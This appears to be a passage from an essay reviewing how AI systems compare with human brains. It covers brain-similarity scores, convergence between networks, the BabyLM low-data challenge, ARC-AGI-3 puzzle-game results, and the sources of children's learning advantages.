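Early in training, models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain activity, but this relation faded after about 2 billion tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probability a model gave each word with how long 180 people took to read it. As the models became better than people at predicting text, these probabilities also matched reading times less well.

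AlKhamissi and colleagues describe this as models outgrowing the human language network, which is a narrower claim than saying they have outgrown the brain. People whose brain damage is confined to language areas can often still do mathematics and reason, so other regions must support those abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend testing whether a model that learns to reason becomes less like the language network and more like the frontoparietal network.

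It is also uncertain how much these scores show about language processing. Untrained models, whose parameters are random, reach about half the score of trained ones, apparently because their design combines information from successive words. A model can also score well by recognising a passage's topic if sentences from that passage appear both in the data used to choose the weights and in the test data. When AlKhamissi and colleagues put each topic in only one of the two datasets, the scores of trained models halved. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues more broadly that there is no criterion yet for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation.

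### Convergence between networks

There is also evidence that AI systems become more like each other as they improve, whether or not they become more like brains. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are coming to represent the world in the same way. The paper compares two networks by finding which items each represents as most similar to a given item, such as a captioned photograph. If three of the ten most similar items are the same for both networks, the overlap is 0.3. Language models that were better at predicting text had more overlap with vision models, even though one kind had learned from words and the other from pictures.

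Huh and colleagues propose that language and vision models overlap because words and pictures both come from one underlying reality, so any system that models either very well has to capture the same structure. If that is right, brains should share the structure too. But the overlap between the models reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not tell whether the rest was noise or a real difference.

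The 2026 vision study partly tests this hypothesis. With little training, networks of different designs had very different scores for similarity to the brain, but their scores became closer with more training. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because two networks can get the same score for different reasons, just as two students can both get half marks by answering different questions correctly. If the networks were also converging on the brain, their scores should have kept rising, unless the measurement limited how high they could go.

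Networks might also resemble people because people produced their training data. Language models learn from human writing, and image networks often learn from labels that people chose. Some of the similarity could therefore come from copying human output, and that part would not be evidence that a system trained without human data would form the same representations.

### Whether AI should borrow more from brains

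Some researchers want engineers to copy the brain more deliberately. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to move and act in its surroundings as skilfully as a real one. They argued that AI research had concentrated on language and games and neglected abilities that animals have been evolving for more than 500 million years.

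The case for modelling AI on the brain is strongest for abilities that evolved long ago, because selection had a very long time to find good solutions. It is weaker for programming and mathematics, where AI systems have reached or passed the level of skilled people mainly through larger networks, more data and better training. Evolutionary mismatch predicts this kind of difference, since the brain should be a better model for tasks it evolved to do.

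Brian Cheung, one of the researchers behind the hypothesis about converging networks, takes nearly the opposite view to Zador. In *Beneficial Misalignment*, Cheung (2026) accepts that similarity to the brain is a useful sign of progress while machines are below human level. He argues that beyond that level, forcing a machine to process information as people do would limit it to what people can do. He thinks researchers should judge machines by whether they achieve the goals people care about, although he agrees that anyone trying to understand the brain needs models that resemble it.

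### Learning from little text

Brains have had the clearest advantage in how they learn. Children learn their first language from 100 million words or fewer, whereas current language models train on trillions, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). At 150 words a minute without a break, it would take about 15 months to speak 100 million words and about 127,000 years to speak ten trillion.

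The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train the best language model they can on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. The latest full results are in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). One task, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. Some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on far more text.

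They did much worse on GLUE, a set of tasks that test understanding of text, where they scored below both the large model and people. Another team found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the conventions of conversation, for instance by saying something irrelevant.

Entries from 2026 show the same contrast. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives 80.75 per cent as the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard in early May. When *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared, the best score with 100 million words was only 59.54 per cent on a test of basic world knowledge, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A modest amount of text therefore seems enough to learn a good deal of grammar, but not much about the world.

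Similar grammar scores are evidence that the models and children have similar abilities, but not that they learn in the same way. The 2025 rules let a model go through its text ten times, whereas children don't hear everything said to them ten times over. In the 2026 entry with the best score for world knowledge, one of the two larger models learned words in an order unrelated to children's, and the standard model used for comparison tended slightly towards the reverse of children's order.

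### Learning unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

People also have a reputation for working out unfamiliar situations quickly. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests this with puzzle games that come without instructions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes. To get 100 per cent, a system has to complete every level at least as efficiently as a human baseline.

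At launch, the best AI score on the non-public games was 0.51 per cent. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78 per cent, and later that month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then scored 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Smaller systems still do badly. Inkling 2 Small, for instance, scored 96.5 per cent on the first ARC-AGI test but only 2.55 per cent on the third.

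Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on what a model can remember during a game. GPT-6 Astra's best result in the standard set-up, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, was 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it reached 99.9 per cent with an adapter that also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra also needed the adapter to score 100 per cent. Using the adapter seems a fair way to compare machines with people, who don't forget their reasoning between moves.

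The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, it is the median number of actions among the people who finished. ARC Prize originally used the second-best person's number of actions, but its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave luck too much influence. A score of 100 per cent now means matching a typical successful player on every level. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

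That is strong evidence against the idea that people will always need less experience than machines to master something new. But it is evidence about the pattern of abilities, and it doesn't show that the machine learned as a brain does. GPT-6 Astra kept compact notes of coordinates, rules and planned moves in a code it had invented. The people had no scratch pad, so they had to hold such details in working memory, which has room for about four items. Part of the machine's advantage may therefore have come from better record-keeping rather than better inference from a few observations.

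The machine also had an enormous amount of training before each game, and the score counts only what happens within the game. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that language models develop the internal mechanisms they need to learn from examples in a prompt only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A system can learn a new game from very little experience because it has already learned from far more text than any person could read. Brains still need far less language to become competent.

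### Where people's advantage might come from

Children may start with knowledge that evolution supplied. In artificial networks, a good starting structure can make up for a lack of data. CORnet-S, whose design imitates connections in the visual cortex, became similar to the brain after very little training, while more flexible designs called vision transformers needed far more pictures to catch up. This comparison is only suggestive, because it concerns similarity to the brain rather than skill at a task.

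Genes cannot supply much detailed knowledge, however. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most 2 bits, and the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses:

(6 × 10⁹ bits) / 10¹⁴ synapses = 0.00006 bits per synapse

The human genome contains about one bit of information for every 17,000 synapses in the brain, which is too little to specify each synapse even if the whole genome described the brain. It must therefore encode general rules for wiring and learning, along with a limited set of expectations about the world, and most of the detail must come from experience.

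Children also see, hear and handle the things that people talk about. This could explain why text-only models trained on as many words as a child encounters learn grammar much better than facts about the world. So far, adding pictures has not closed the gap. In 2024, no entry that learned from both text and pictures beat the organisers' own models, and the only such entry in 2025 scored 26.7 on tests involving vision, compared with 49.7 for the organisers' best model. But the organisers provided processed image data, which may have limited what models could learn, and a captioned photograph conveys much less than handling an object does. Children who are born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight is not essential for learning language.

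The remaining possibility is that the brain has a better learning method. BabyLM shows that the method matters when the amount of text is fixed. With the same 100 million words, a plain GPT-2 model averaged 55.4 on the language tasks, while the best version of GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones, averaged 63.0. Many teams have tried to imitate childhood more directly by giving models simple text before difficult text, but the most successful entries changed the model's design or training task instead.

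These explanations are compatible, and no experiment has yet separated their effects. I think children's advantage in grammar most likely comes from a better starting structure and a better learning method, while experience beyond language matters more for knowledge of the world.

### Why different does not mean better

A network that differs from the brain may be better, worse or equally good. An untrained language model is less like the brain than a trained one, and it is useless. The image networks that rely on watermarks are more accurate on ImageNet, but they may be no better at recognising objects in general, because a watermark doesn't help in recognising a real dog.

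Cheung's main example of a useful difference is a move that the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated that a person would have played the move about one time in 10,000, and the move helped it win the game. But the evidence that the move was good is that AlphaGo won, not that a person was unlikely to play it, since most moves that a human expert would never play are bad.

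To find out whether similarity to the brain helps or hurts performance, researchers have to change the similarity and measure the effect. Gokce and colleagues did this by training image networks on brain recordings as well as labelled pictures. In one network, the similarity score rose from 0.529 to 0.535 while object-recognition accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. The loss might have little to do with brains, since adding a second training goal can reduce performance on the first. Xie and Alanwar cite an experiment on language models with the opposite result. Researchers identified patterns of activity that the models shared with human brains. Strengthening these patterns while the models worked on reasoning problems raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points.
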